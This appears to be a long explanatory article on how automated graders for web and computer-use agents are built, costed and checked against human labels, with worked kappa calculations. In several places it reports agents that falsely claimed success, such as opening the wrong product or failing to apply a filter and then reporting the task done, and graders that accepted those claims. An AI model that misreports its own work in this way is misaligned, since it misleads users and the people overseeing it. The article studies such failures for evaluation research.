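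A model can give different verdicts on the same attempt, so Rosset and colleagues allow the grader to repeat steps 7 to 9 several times. It then takes the median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome. Repetition can't recover a screenshot that the grader dropped in step 4, because every repeat uses the same selected screenshots.

### Letting the grader look for evidence

Some newer graders, like human annotators, choose which screenshots to open as they work. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents on desktop software, the grader reads the agent's reasoning and actions and picks the steps most likely to contain evidence for each criterion. It then opens the screenshots from those steps and can ask for more if they aren't enough.

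This saves the grader from looking at every image, but the agent's account now influences which ones it opens. If the agent never mentions that it added a warranty, the grader may not open the screenshot that shows it. Desktop screenshots can also be incomplete. A terminal window, for instance, shows only a few lines of a program's output. *OpenComputer* found that scripts that directly read the software's state matched people's verdicts better.

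Lù and colleagues compared two ways of giving models a recording of up to 300 screenshots. In the first, the model received the recording in a single request, which for some models required merging screenshots in groups of four. In the second, the model worked as a coding agent that could open screenshots and search the actions with tools.

GPT-5.5 was more accurate with tools, while Qwen 3.6 27B was less accurate. The setups with and without tools also differed in how they managed the model's memory and presented the images, so the comparison doesn't show what caused these differences. Still, a grader design that works well with one model may not work well with another.

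*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a grader that uses tools to look for evidence and abstains if the recording contains none for a requirement. The Odysseys grader cannot abstain. If an agent opened a page but no screenshot captured it, the grader must either fail the agent unfairly or guess that it succeeded. If the grader could abstain, researchers would know to check the item themselves, but each abstention would leave a gap in the score.

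### What does grading cost?

The table below estimates the work needed to grade one attempt with 100 steps and six requirements. It assumes one screenshot per step and no repeated voting. For the Universal Verifier, it assumes at most five screenshots per criterion and leaves out error diagnosis.

| Grader | Requests to a model | Screenshots processed, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 1 | 30 by default |
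| WebJudge | 102 | 100, plus the selected ones again |
| Odysseys | 6 | 600 |
| Universal Verifier | Up to 138 | 100, plus up to 30 again |

WebJudge needs one request to list the key points, 100 to rate the screenshots and one to give the verdict. This total does not depend on the number of requirements.

The estimate for the Universal Verifier follows from the breakdown that Rosset and colleagues give:

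requests = 3 + screenshots + different screenshots selected + 5

The grader uses its first three requests to write the rubric, check it and score it without images. It uses the last five for steps 6 to 9, with two for step 6. In a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the grader selected 10 different screenshots, which gives 3 + 47 + 10 + 5 = 65 requests. In an attempt with 100 screenshots and six criteria, it could select five screenshots for each criterion, or up to 30 in all, which gives 3 + 100 + 30 + 5 = 138 requests. If the selections overlapped as much as they did in the typical attempt, the total would be about 128. Running the last three steps three times each would add six requests.

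The number of requests is a poor guide to how much the model has to process. Odysseys needs only six requests, but each contains all 100 screenshots, so the model processes several times as many images as it would under WebJudge. Grading Opus 4.6 on all 1,225 Odysseys items, with about 81 screenshots for each, means processing roughly 100,000 screenshots, compared with about 16,000 if each screenshot were rated once, as in WebJudge.

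Jang and colleagues keep the price down by using a small model. They might save more by moving the rubric item, which the Odysseys requests put before the actions and screenshots, to the end of each request. Many AI providers charge less for input that starts the same way as an earlier request, and the provider could then reuse most of the input for all six items. The change might also affect the verdicts, so the researchers would have to test the grader again.

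Small models can help the other designs too. Rosset and colleagues suggest using one to rate screenshots for relevance. Xue and colleagues trained their own, WebJudge-7B, so each attempt needs only two requests to a larger commercial model. The small model still has to process every screenshot, but researchers can run it on their own hardware.

Waiting time depends on which requests can run at once. The six Odysseys requests are independent, so they can all run at the same time. The Universal Verifier can rate all the screenshots at once, but most of its other steps need the results of earlier ones. *VeriCUA* uses tens of model and tool calls per attempt, about ten times as many as a single-request grader, and recommends its method for filtering data and training agents rather than for interactive use.

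### Can an AI agent design the grader?

The Universal Verifier has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of instructions for the models. One of its designers developed it over three weeks and 32 experiments, testing each version against human labels on 140 attempts. Rosset and colleagues then tried to automate this work with Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, running on Claude Opus 4.6.

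In the first version of the experiment, the agent received the grader's code with all the instructions deleted, along with the general design principles, such as keeping process and outcome separate. It could rewrite the instructions, run the grader on the 140 attempts and see how well the verdicts matched the human labels. Its goal was to improve that match, measured by Cohen's kappa, without increasing the rate of false passes. The system automatically undid any change that increased that rate, and a second agent checked that the first wasn't copying test examples into the instructions.

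The agent completed its experiments in about a day, or 5% of the expert's time. Rosset and colleagues put the result at roughly 70% of expert quality. Kappa levelled off at around 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert, a ratio closer to 80%, so the 70% is best taken as a rough estimate.

The expert noticed that the grader was failing many attempts over trivial faults and wrote a general rule to separate small faults from critical ones. Insights like this produced large improvements. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds or tightened the wording to fix individual errors.

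This was also easier than designing a grader from scratch, because the remaining code already divided the work into steps and the principles explained what those steps were for. The result therefore shows how well the agent could write instructions for an expert's design, but not whether it would have thought of rating every screenshot against every criterion.

In the second version, the agent started from the expert's finished grader and improved on the expert's best result. The most useful change was giving the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome. If the score was 95% or higher, that step had to name a specific critical problem before it could fail the attempt. The agent also made the grader state whether certain named rules applied, because the model sometimes missed rules in the roughly 1,800 lines of instructions.

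Some of this improvement may be luck, because the grader's kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 when the instructions stayed the same. After its most useful change, the agent reran the grader unchanged, got 0.64 and concluded that the earlier result had been lucky. It then restored a set of changes it had rejected two runs before, and this time kept them.

The expert and the agent also measured the grader on the same 140 attempts they used to improve it, so some of their rules may suit those attempts better than new ones. A fairer comparison would run both finished graders several times on attempts that neither the expert nor the agent had seen.

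## How is agreement between a grader and people calculated?

Researchers check an automated grader by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same attempts. For each attempt, or each rubric item, there are four possible results:

| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Human passes it | *a*: both pass | *b*: false fail |
| Human fails it | *c*: false pass | *d*: both fail |

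Each letter stands for a count, and *n* is the total. Most studies report some of these measures:

- accuracy = (*a* + *d*) ÷ *n*, the share of verdicts that match
- precision = *a* ÷ (*a* + *c*), the share of the grader's passes that people also passed
- recall = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), the share of people's passes that the grader also passed
- F1 = 2*a* ÷ (2*a* + *b* + *c*), a single number that is high only if precision and recall are both high
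- Cohen's kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each kept the same pass rate but gave out its passes at random:

chance agreement = (human pass rate × grader pass rate) + (human fail rate × grader fail rate)

Suppose people pass 90 out of 100 items. A grader that passes everything without looking at the screenshots has an accuracy of 90%, a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.95. The agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so its kappa is 0.

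### The Odysseys figures

Jang and colleagues compared two graders with people's marks on attempts by Opus 4.6. One was their own item-by-item grader, which passes a task only if every rubric item passes. The other was WebJudge, the whole-trajectory grader from Online-Mind2Web. They published these results:

| What the study compared | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
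| Item-by-item grader, whole tasks | 0.926 | 0.901 | 0.970 | 0.934 | 0.849 |
| WebJudge, whole tasks | 0.752 | 0.842 | 0.696 | 0.762 | 0.508 |
| Item-by-item grader, single items | 0.923 | 0.939 | 0.960 | 0.949 | 0.788 |

The paper doesn't give the four counts behind each row, but for whole tasks they can be worked out from the reported figures. The study describes 120 attempts, but the reported accuracy of 0.926 is impossible with that number, since 111 matches would give 0.925 and 112 would give 0.933. With 121 attempts, exactly one set of counts fits each grader. An earlier draft by Jang and colleagues also points to 121, since it gives Opus 4.6 a perfect-score rate of 52.9%, which is 64 out of 121 but not a possible share of 120.

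The counts in this table are therefore a reconstruction and not published data:

| | Both pass | Only the human passes | Only the grader passes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-by-item grader | 64 | 2 | 7 | 48 |
| WebJudge | 48 | 21 | 9 | 43 |

The kappa for the item-by-item grader takes four steps:

1. The verdicts match on 64 + 48 = 112 of the 121 attempts, an accuracy of 0.9256.
2. People pass 64 + 2 = 66 attempts and fail 55. The grader passes 64 + 7 = 71 and fails 50.
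3. Chance agreement is (66 × 71 + 55 × 50) ÷ 121² = 7,436 ÷ 14,641 = 0.5079.
4. Kappa is (0.9256 − 0.5079) ÷ (1 − 0.5079) = 0.4177 ÷ 0.4921 = 0.849.

Kappa is also the proportion by which disagreements fall below the number expected by chance. Two judges with these pass rates who marked at random would disagree on about 60 attempts. The grader and the annotators disagreed on nine, which is 85% fewer. For WebJudge, there were 30 disagreements, compared with about 61 expected by chance, so its kappa is close to a half.

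A different set of 121 attempts would have given slightly different values. A rough standard error for kappa is:

√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ *n*) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The standard error for the item-by-item grader is 0.048. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.94. The interval for WebJudge is about 0.36 to 0.66. The two intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which attempts the researchers labelled. However, the intervals account only for that chance, not for anything unfair in the comparison itself.

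### Errors that raise or lower the success rate

Kappa stays the same if the false passes and false fails trade places, so it can't show whether a grader is too lenient or too strict. The counts can:

grader's success rate − human success rate = (false passes − false fails) ÷ *n*

The item-by-item grader made seven false passes and two false fails, so it put Opus 4.6's success rate at 58.7%, about four points above the annotators' 54.5%. WebJudge made nine false passes and 21 false fails, so it put the success rate at 47.1%, almost ten points below the 57.0% that people found.

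A grader can also report the right success rate while misjudging many attempts, if its two kinds of error cancel out. If WebJudge had made 15 errors of each kind, its success rate would have matched the annotators' exactly, even though it misjudged a quarter of the attempts. That might be acceptable for a leaderboard, but it would be a serious problem for a developer who wants to train a new agent on successful attempts, because many of the attempts collected would be failures.

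### Why kappa falls when most items pass

The item-by-item grader was almost equally accurate on single items (0.923) and whole tasks (0.926), but its kappa was lower on items (0.788) than on tasks (0.849). Most of the difference in kappa arises because people passed about 75% of the items but about 54% of the tasks, since an attempt can fail as a whole and still pass most of its items.

The 75% share of items that people passed follows from the published measures. With a recall of 0.960, false fails equal 4.0% of the items people passed. With a precision of 0.939, false passes equal another 6.2% of those items. The two kinds of error therefore total 10.2% of the items people passed. They also make up 7.7% of all items, so people passed 7.7 ÷ 10.2, or about 75%, of all items.

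Two judges who both pass three-quarters of the items will often agree by chance. Chance agreement is about 64% for the items and 51% for the tasks, so the same accuracy gives lower chance-corrected agreement on the items. The next table holds accuracy at 92.6% and assumes that the grader and the human pass the same share of items.

| Share of items that pass | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
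| 50% | 50.0% | 0.85 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 82.0% | 0.59 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.22 |

*AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow required procedures, contains an extreme example of high raw agreement with a low kappa. It compares two automated checks of whether the record of an agent's tool use supports its answer. The two checks gave the same verdict on 77.6% of 1,917 attempts, but their kappa was only 0.09. One check accepted 20.9% of the answers and the other 6.4%, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance.

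Some researchers treat this effect as a distortion. *iOSWorld* reports an accuracy of 86% and a kappa of 0.69 on single items, and describes the kappa as "mechanically lower" because 67% of the items pass. The effect there is small, since the same accuracy with a 50% pass rate would give a kappa of 0.72.

The lower kappa on items also points to a real weakness that accuracy hides. Suppose people pass 900 of 1,000 items, and the grader makes 37 false passes and 37 false fails. The grader has then passed 37 of the 100 items that people failed. If people had passed only 500 items, the same number of errors would give the same accuracy, but the false passes would be only about 7% of the failed items. In Odysseys, the grader passed about 19% of the items that people had failed, but only 13% of the failed tasks.

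F1, by contrast, is higher for items (0.949) than for tasks (0.934) because it leaves out cases where both judges fail an item, and it tends to rise as passes become more common. If F1 were calculated for "fail" verdicts instead, it would be only about 0.84 for items.

All this makes it risky to compare kappas from different benchmarks, or to rely on the usual labels, such as "substantial" or "almost perfect". A better comparison is with the kappa between two people who judged the same items as the grader. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work on live websites, the kappa between grader and people was 0.628, nearly as high as the 0.642 between the two annotators.

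### More than two marks

Kappa needs a small change when judges can give partial credit. EverydayBench also asks whether a web page supports what an agent claimed, with three possible answers: matched, partial match and not matched. Ordinary kappa would treat "matched" against "partial match" as just as bad a disagreement as "matched" against "not matched". Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a size:

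weighted kappa = 1 − (average disagreement observed ÷ average disagreement expected by chance)

EverydayBench calculates kappa with linear weights, so a gap of two levels counts twice as much as a gap of one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses quadratic weights for one of its scores, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much. Quadratic weights penalize near misses relatively less, so the two kinds of kappa are not interchangeable. When the only grades are pass and fail, both give ordinary, unweighted kappa.

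For averaged scores, researchers can also correlate the share of items the grader passed on each attempt with the share people passed. In iOSWorld, this correlation is 0.85. A correlation shows whether the grader and people agree on which attempts were better, but it does not detect a constant bias. If a grader scored every attempt ten points higher than people did, the correlation would still be perfect.

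### How fair is the Odysseys comparison?

The item-by-item grader had a large advantage over WebJudge because it received the same rubric that the annotators used, while WebJudge had only the user's request to grade against. If a requirement was missing from the rubric, neither the item-by-item grader nor the annotators had to check it.

The Chromebook rubric, for example, omits the user's request to leave four pages open. If an agent met every requirement in the rubric but closed the pages, WebJudge could correctly fail it, and the study would count that as a false fail. WebJudge's strict filter rules could also fail an attempt that meets the rubric. Some of WebJudge's 21 false fails may therefore reflect a different standard rather than poor judgement.

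The model behind the graders probably doesn't explain the gap, since Jang and colleagues say they used the same one in all their experiments. The study shows that a small model can apply a given rubric to a long attempt much as people do, but not how often a perfect score means the user would be satisfied. Researchers could test this by asking new annotators to judge the attempts from the request alone, then comparing both graders with those labels. They could also give WebJudge the rubric and see how much of the gap disappears.

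In the reconstructed counts, people passed 66 attempts in the comparison with the item-by-item grader but 69 in the comparison with WebJudge, so the two graders were not compared against identical human labels. The annotators may also have given overall verdicts that didn't always match their item marks, or the two comparisons may have covered slightly different attempts. The effect is probably small, because even if the three extra passes were all mistakes that counted against WebJudge, correcting them would raise its kappa only to 0.56.

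#### One agent

All the labelled attempts came from Opus 4.6, which succeeded on about half of them. Agreement could be quite different for a weaker agent. If the item-by-item grader still failed 2 of every 66 good attempts and passed 7 of every 55 bad ones, it would report a 21% success rate for an agent that completes 10% of its tasks. More than half of the grader's passes would be false, and its kappa would fall to 0.56.

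The grader's error rates evidently vary between models, though. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the weakest model in the paper, earned a perfect score on only 1.0% of the tasks, so the grader can't have wrongly passed much more than 1% of its failures. Weak agents probably fail in more obvious ways, such as never opening the right website. We therefore can't assume that the figures for Opus 4.6 apply to other models.

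The direction of a grader's errors may also change from one agent to another. WebJudge gave lower success rates than the item-by-item grader to the three strongest models, but higher ones to the other five. Qwen-3.5-4B, for example, passed 18.3% of the tasks according to WebJudge and 10.7% according to the item-by-item grader. Without human labels for those attempts, we can't tell which grader was closer to human judgement. But WebJudge understated success on Opus 4.6 and may not do the same for weaker agents. A grader that is too strict with strong agents and too lenient with weak ones would make the gap between them look smaller than it is.

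The remedy is to label attempts by several agents and report agreement for each agent separately. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a method for testing agents that talk with users, does this for four agent models. iOSWorld checked its graders on 32 attempts by a second model, GPT-5.4 Mini.

*MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents that use a personal computer, reuses the item-by-item grader and cites the Odysseys study as evidence that the grader is reliable. But MyPCBench has 1,191 different rubric items, written for different tasks, so the grader's agreement with people could be higher or lower on them.

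#### Which attempts, items and grader?

The earlier draft helps explain why the final paper reports 1,225 item pairs for only 120 annotated attempts. In that draft, the benchmark had 120 tasks with 699 items, and Jang and colleagues had annotated all 120 Opus 4.6 attempts. The 1,225 may be a mistake from updating the paper, or they may have labelled more items without changing the number of attempts.

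The draft also reported lower agreement for the item-by-item grader than the final paper does, with a kappa of 0.705 on items and 0.717 on tasks. WebJudge's kappa was 0.501, almost the same as in the final paper. The paper doesn't explain why only the item-by-item grader's kappa rose. New attempts, corrected labels or a better grader could each be the reason. If the researchers revised the grader after studying its mistakes on these attempts, the final kappa would overstate the grader's agreement with people on new ones.

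The labelled attempts also don't seem to match the runs behind the published scores. In the final results, Opus 4.6 has a perfect score on 44 of the 45 easy tasks and 33 of the 46 medium ones, or 77 in total. The original 120 tasks included all of these tasks. If the labels covered the same tasks and runs, the grader should have passed at least 77 of the labelled attempts, but the reconstruction has it passing only 71.

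There is some doubt about which grader the study tested. In the paper, the grader receives all the screenshots and judges the item once. On the project's website, Jang and colleagues instead say that an item passes if any single step satisfies it. That rule could be more lenient, because an item could pass even if a later step undid it. In iOSWorld's tests, a step-by-step grader made 188 false passes on single items, compared with 79 for one that saw the whole attempt.

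#### Items that fail together

The standard error formula assumes that the verdicts are independent. This is doubtful for rubric items because several belong to the same attempt. A blocked website may affect three items at once, and a grader that misreads one screenshot may get two items wrong.

From the published figures, the grader's errors appear to cluster in certain attempts. It wrongly failed 4% of the items that people had passed. If these errors were spread evenly, an attempt with six good items would have about a 22% chance of having at least one wrongly failed, and the grader would have failed about 14 of the 66 attempts that people considered perfect, but it failed only two. Most of the wrongly failed items must therefore belong to attempts that had failed anyway, where another failed item doesn't change the task's verdict. This also explains how the grader can be as accurate on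 whole tasks as on single items, even though it could make a mistake on any of the several items in a task.

If the 699 items were independent, the 95% interval for the item-level kappa would be about 0.73 to 0.84. If errors on the same attempt had a correlation of 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the 699 items would carry about as much information as 290 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 0.70 to 0.87.

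With the cluster bootstrap, there is no need to guess the correlation. A program draws 120 attempts at random from the 120 in the study, allowing repeats, and keeps all the items of each attempt together. It calculates kappa for the new sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* uses this method for one of its scores, resampling 135 whole submissions instead of the separate judgements within them.

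### Choosing which attempts to label

Labelling is slow, so researchers usually check only a sample of the attempts. A random sample works badly when one verdict is rare. If a grader passes 6% of attempts, a random sample of 50 will contain about three passes, which is too few to estimate the grader's precision.

Since the grader's verdicts are available for every attempt, researchers can divide the attempts into passes and fails and draw a fixed number from each group. This is called stratified sampling. The sample then has the wrong mix of passes and fails, and the researchers have to correct for it. Let *q* be the share of all attempts that the grader passed. Let *u* be the share of the sampled passes that people also passed, and *v* the share of the sampled fails that people passed. The estimated shares of all attempts are:

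- both pass: *q* × *u*
- only the human passes: (1 − *q*) × *v*
- only the grader passes: *q* × (1 − *u*)
- both fail: (1 − *q*) × (1 − *v*)

These four shares can replace the counts in all the earlier formulas, with *n* equal to 1.

Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure in *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* to check the graders they used to test a memory system for agents. They ran agents with and without the system on WebVoyager and on MMSearch-Plus, a benchmark of searches that involve images. They drew 50 attempts from each of the four combinations of setup and benchmark, 20 that the grader had passed and 30 that it had failed. Three annotators labelled all 200 attempts, and each attempt received the majority label.

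Two of the four samples show how much the correction can matter. The error counts in this table are reconstructed from the published percentages.

| | WebVoyager, with the memory system | MMSearch-Plus, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts the grader passed | 51.8% | 5.8% |
| False passes among 20 sampled passes | 1 | 2 |
| False fails among 30 sampled fails | 2 | 1 |
| Kappa in the sample | 0.88 | 0.87 |
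| Corrected accuracy | 94.2% | 96.3% |
| Corrected kappa | 0.884 | 0.717 |
| Corrected recall | 94% | 62% |

The grader made three mistakes in each sample of 50, and the uncorrected kappas are nearly identical. But out of every 1,000 attempts on MMSearch-Plus, the grader would pass only 58 and fail 942, so the one false fail among the 30 fails in the sample represents about 31 attempts. People would pass about 83 of the 1,000 attempts, and the grader would miss about 31 of those. In the uncorrected sample, it seems to miss only one of 19 successes.

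The correction also magnifies sampling error. One false fail in 30 is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 17%. At the upper end, the agent's real success rate on MMSearch-Plus would be about 21%, instead of the 8.33% that Sui and colleagues estimate. Labelling more of the grader's fails, which make up 94% of the attempts, would have made their estimate more precise.

The paper also uses the human labels to check its main result. The memory system raised the success rate on WebVoyager by 15.52 points when scored by the grader and by 15.53 when scored by people. The two gains should be close if the grader makes similar errors with and without the system, because its biases then cancel out. But samples of this size leave an uncertainty of about ten points in either direction, so such a close match is partly luck.

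#### Hiding the verdict

The annotators for this study didn't know the grader's verdict or whether the agent had used the memory system. People who see a verdict may go along with it, as the Browserbase annotators perhaps did, and people who know which system is supposed to be better may look harder for its successes. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of agents that work in teams, four annotators labelled 50 successes and 50 failures without knowing the model, its score or the grader's label.

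In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger blind check. They built training tasks for 16 desktop programs and used GPT-5.4 to score each attempt from 0 to 1, accepting those that scored at least 0.75. Three annotators then labelled 30 accepted and 30 rejected attempts for each program, or 960 in total. They judged that 5 of the 480 accepted attempts fell short of full success and that 25 of the 480 rejected attempts were full successes.

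Shi and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.0% and a kappa of 0.94 after correcting for each program's real acceptance rate. The uncorrected figures are almost the same, at 96.9% and 0.94, because the grader accepted between 46% and 59% of each program's attempts, which is close to the half-and-half mix in the sample.

They use "false-negative rate" for the share of rejected attempts that were really successes, which is 25 out of 480, or 5.2%. The term normally means the share of real successes that the grader rejected, which is about 4.5% here. The two figures are close only because about half the attempts passed. In the MMSearch-Plus sample, the share of rejected attempts that were really successes would be 3%, while the share of real successes that were rejected would be 38%.

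The definition of a pass has a much larger effect. The annotators could label each attempt a full success, a partial success or a failure, and Shi and colleagues counted only full successes as passes. This fits their grader, whose threshold is meant to keep unfinished work out of the training data. Of the 480 rejected attempts, 406 were partial successes. If these had counted as human passes, the same grader and labels would have given a kappa of only about 0.1.

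Jang and colleagues could use stratified sampling to check their grader on weaker agents. The grader gave GPT-5.4-mini a perfect score on 21 of the 200 Odysseys tasks. Annotators could label all 21, plus a random 60 of the 179 attempts that the grader failed. Each label in the second group would represent about three attempts. With these 81 labels, fewer than the study used for Opus 4.6, they could estimate how many of the 21 successes were real and how many successes the grader had missed.

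## How closely do automated graders match people?

Published figures for the same grader can differ widely. WebVoyager's grader matched people's verdicts on 85.3% of attempts when its developers tested it in 2024, but on 48% in one of the tests Rosset and colleagues ran two years later. The table shows results for two whole-trajectory graders, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, with the grading model in brackets. WebTailBench is another set of web tasks.

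| Grader | Tested by | Attempts | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's (GPT-4V) | He and colleagues | 300 by their own agent on WebVoyager | 85.3% | 0.70 |
| WebVoyager's (GPT-4o) | Xue and colleagues | Five agents on Online-Mind2Web | 73.9% | Not reported |
| WebVoyager's (GPT-4o) | Rosset and colleagues | 140 by Fara-7B on WebTailBench | 67% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager's (GPT-4o) | Rosset and colleagues | 106 by Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web | 48% | 0.13 |
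| WebJudge (o4-mini) | Xue and colleagues | Six agents on Online-Mind2Web | 85.7% | Not reported |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | Rosset and colleagues | 140 by Fara-7B on WebTailBench | 72% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | Rosset and colleagues | 106 by Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web | 64% | 0.26 |

In the Odysseys study, WebJudge's accuracy was in between, at 75.2%.

### The early results

For 300 tasks, He and colleagues had three annotators judge each attempt and then settle their differences. GPT-4V's agreement with the settled labels, measured by kappa, was 0.51 when given only the last screenshot and 0.70 when given all of them. Agreement among the annotators before discussion was also 0.70, so He and colleagues considered GPT-4V a promising substitute for human judges. But none of these attempts lasted more than 15 steps.

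Xue and colleagues had at least two annotators label each of about 1,800 attempts by six agents on 300 tasks. They also retested older graders, and found that one that uses only the last screenshot agreed with people about 79% of the time, and one that relies on the agent's actions and reasoning agreed 67% of the time. WebVoyager's grader often accepted answers that agents had made up, which led to many false passes. Its agreement with people fell as Operator's attempts got longer, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

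Xue and colleagues report WebJudge's accuracy but not its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Their published success rates imply a kappa between 0.65 and 0.74 for each of the six agents when WebJudge ran on o4-mini. WebJudge was less accurate on the two strongest agents (82% and 84%) than on the other four (85% to 89%), but this is weak evidence that capable agents are harder to grade, because most of the difference disappears in the kappas. The weaker agents failed about 70% of their tasks, so a grader would agree with people more often by chance on those agents.

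WebJudge-7B, the small model that Xue and colleagues trained to select screenshots, raised the average accuracy to 87.0%. Its training data came from three of the six agents, but it still averaged 86.0% on the other three, slightly above the version that used o4-mini throughout.

### Why the same grader gets such different results

Both studies ran WebJudge with o4-mini on Online-Mind2Web, so the choice of benchmark or grading model can't explain the fall from 85.7% to 64%. The agents' success rates also differed between the studies, which affects both accuracy and kappa. The false-pass rate avoids this problem because it is the share of human-judged failures that the grader passed. Xue and colleagues' figures imply a rate between 5% and 17%, depending on the agent, while Rosset and colleagues found 40%.

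Part of the gap probably comes from the evidence the annotators used. Xue and colleagues' annotators judged each attempt from the task, the actions and the screenshots, the same evidence WebJudge receives. If an agent found the right page and then reported something false, neither the annotators nor WebJudge would necessarily have penalised it. The Browserbase annotators did consider what the agent told the user, and Fara-7B, the agent in the second study, often made false or unfounded claims.

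The two teams may also have defined success differently. Rosset and colleagues count an unrequested purchase as an outcome failure even if the agent did everything else correctly, whereas WebJudge's instructions focus on the requirements in the request.

The Browserbase annotators had also seen the Universal Verifier's verdicts before they gave the labels used in this comparison. The published rates imply that they passed 29 of the 106 attempts at first and only 17 after seeing the verdicts. Some of WebJudge's apparent false passes may therefore be attempts that the annotators had passed when judging independently. But even if WebJudge had passed all 12 of those attempts, its false-pass rate against the first labels would still be about 31%, so the agent and the standard of judgement must account for much of the gap.

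Errors in human labels can also make a grader look better or worse than it is. If people wrongly label an attempt a success, a strict grader that fails it is scored as wrong, and a lenient grader that passes it is scored as right. An expert rechecked 30 successes from AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues labelled, and rejected eight. With a sample this small, the true share of doubtful successes could be from about 14% to 44%. The expert worked with the Universal Verifier's developers and applied their rules for outcomes, so some of the eight rejections may reflect a stricter standard rather than labelling mistakes.

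### Three graders on the same attempts

Rosset and colleagues' collection, CUAVerifierBench, compares several graders on the same attempts and labels. The table shows their agreement with people on outcomes. The false-fail rate is the share of human-passed attempts that the grader failed.

| Grader (model) | Kappa, 140 attempts | False passes | False fails | Kappa, 106 attempts | False passes | False fails |
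|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge (GPT-5.2) | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| WebVoyager's (GPT-4o) | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's (GPT-5.2) | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |

The Universal Verifier very rarely passes a failed attempt, but it rejects almost a third of the successful ones. This suits a developer who wants clean training data but is less suitable for measuring how often an agent succeeds. People passed about 58% of the 140 attempts, while the Universal Verifier passed only an estimated 40%, based on its error rates. WebJudge on o4-mini passed about 48%, and WebVoyager's grader on GPT-4o passed about 63%.

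The grader with the lowest kappa on those attempts gave the most accurate success rate because its false passes and false fails nearly cancelled out. Its errors didn't cancel out on the other 106 attempts, of which people passed about 16%, the Universal Verifier about 18%, WebJudge 48% and WebVoyager's grader 65%.

Rosset and colleagues credit the Universal Verifier's results to its design, because the older graders still did worse when given GPT-5.2. WebJudge's kappa on the 140 attempts fell with the newer model, because WebJudge rejected more than half the successes. Comparisons between graders using the same model also support their view. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.53 on those attempts and WebVoyager's grader had 0.31. With o4-mini, the Universal Verifier had 0.59 and WebJudge had 0.44.

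The Universal Verifier's very low false-pass rate also depends on the model it runs on. It passed 36% of the failed attempts with GPT-4o and 15% with o4-mini. Its developers tuned it on the same 140 attempts, which gives it an advantage over the older graders.

### Do graders match people as well as people match each other?

Rosset and colleagues say that automated graders match people. On the Browserbase attempts, the Universal Verifier's kappa with the human labels was 0.58, while two annotators had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 with each other. But people gave the labels used for the 0.58 figure after seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader's kappa with the labels people gave independently was only 0.39.

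The published rates imply the counts behind that difference. The Universal Verifier passed 15 attempts, and people agreed with 11 of those passes both before and after they saw its verdicts. The number of attempts that people passed but the grader failed fell from 18 to 6. Those changes may well have been corrections, but the independent labels don't support the claim. The grader's raw agreement with them was 79%, about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other. However, both the grader and the majority label failed most attempts, so more of that agreement could be due to chance.

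Even independent labels can make this comparison unfair. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studies graders of code summaries and commit messages, warns that when people disagree, combining their labels often makes a grader appear to match or surpass them. This happens because a combined label contains fewer mistakes than one person's label.

If three annotators are each right 88% of the time, any two of them will agree on about 79% of attempts. A grader that is also right 88% of the time will agree with the majority vote of the three on about 85%. The grader looks better than a person, though it is exactly as accurate. A fairer test would compare each annotator with the combined verdict of the others, and the grader with those same verdicts.

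In the WebVoyager study, the grader's 0.70 measures its agreement with settled labels, whereas the annotators' 0.70 measures their agreement with each other before discussion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, so the match between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What causes false passes?

Lù and colleagues tested 12 language-model graders on AgentRewardBench and found that none had a precision above 70%. A GPT-4o grader that read a text description of the final page was the most precise. It passed 83.1% of the successful attempts, but three in ten of the attempts it passed had failed.

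These graders often accepted the agent's account of what it had done. In one task, a user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had chosen the right one, and the grader accepted this claim. In another, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then reported success. The grader repeated the claim, though no filter was active.

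Graders also missed details in the request. The grader passed the agent that put Cocoa Puffs in the cart without buying them, and its explanation stated that the agent had "purchased" the cereal. Graders sometimes missed a mistake in the agent's last action. One agent found the driving time from an animal shelter to a park in Pittsburgh but reported that the task was impossible. The grader passed it based on the correct time shown on the screen.

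Detecting side effects was harder still. A grader running on the small model GPT-4o mini had a precision of about 7%, so roughly 13 of every 14 warnings were false. It also missed many real side effects, even though its instructions included a separate question about them.

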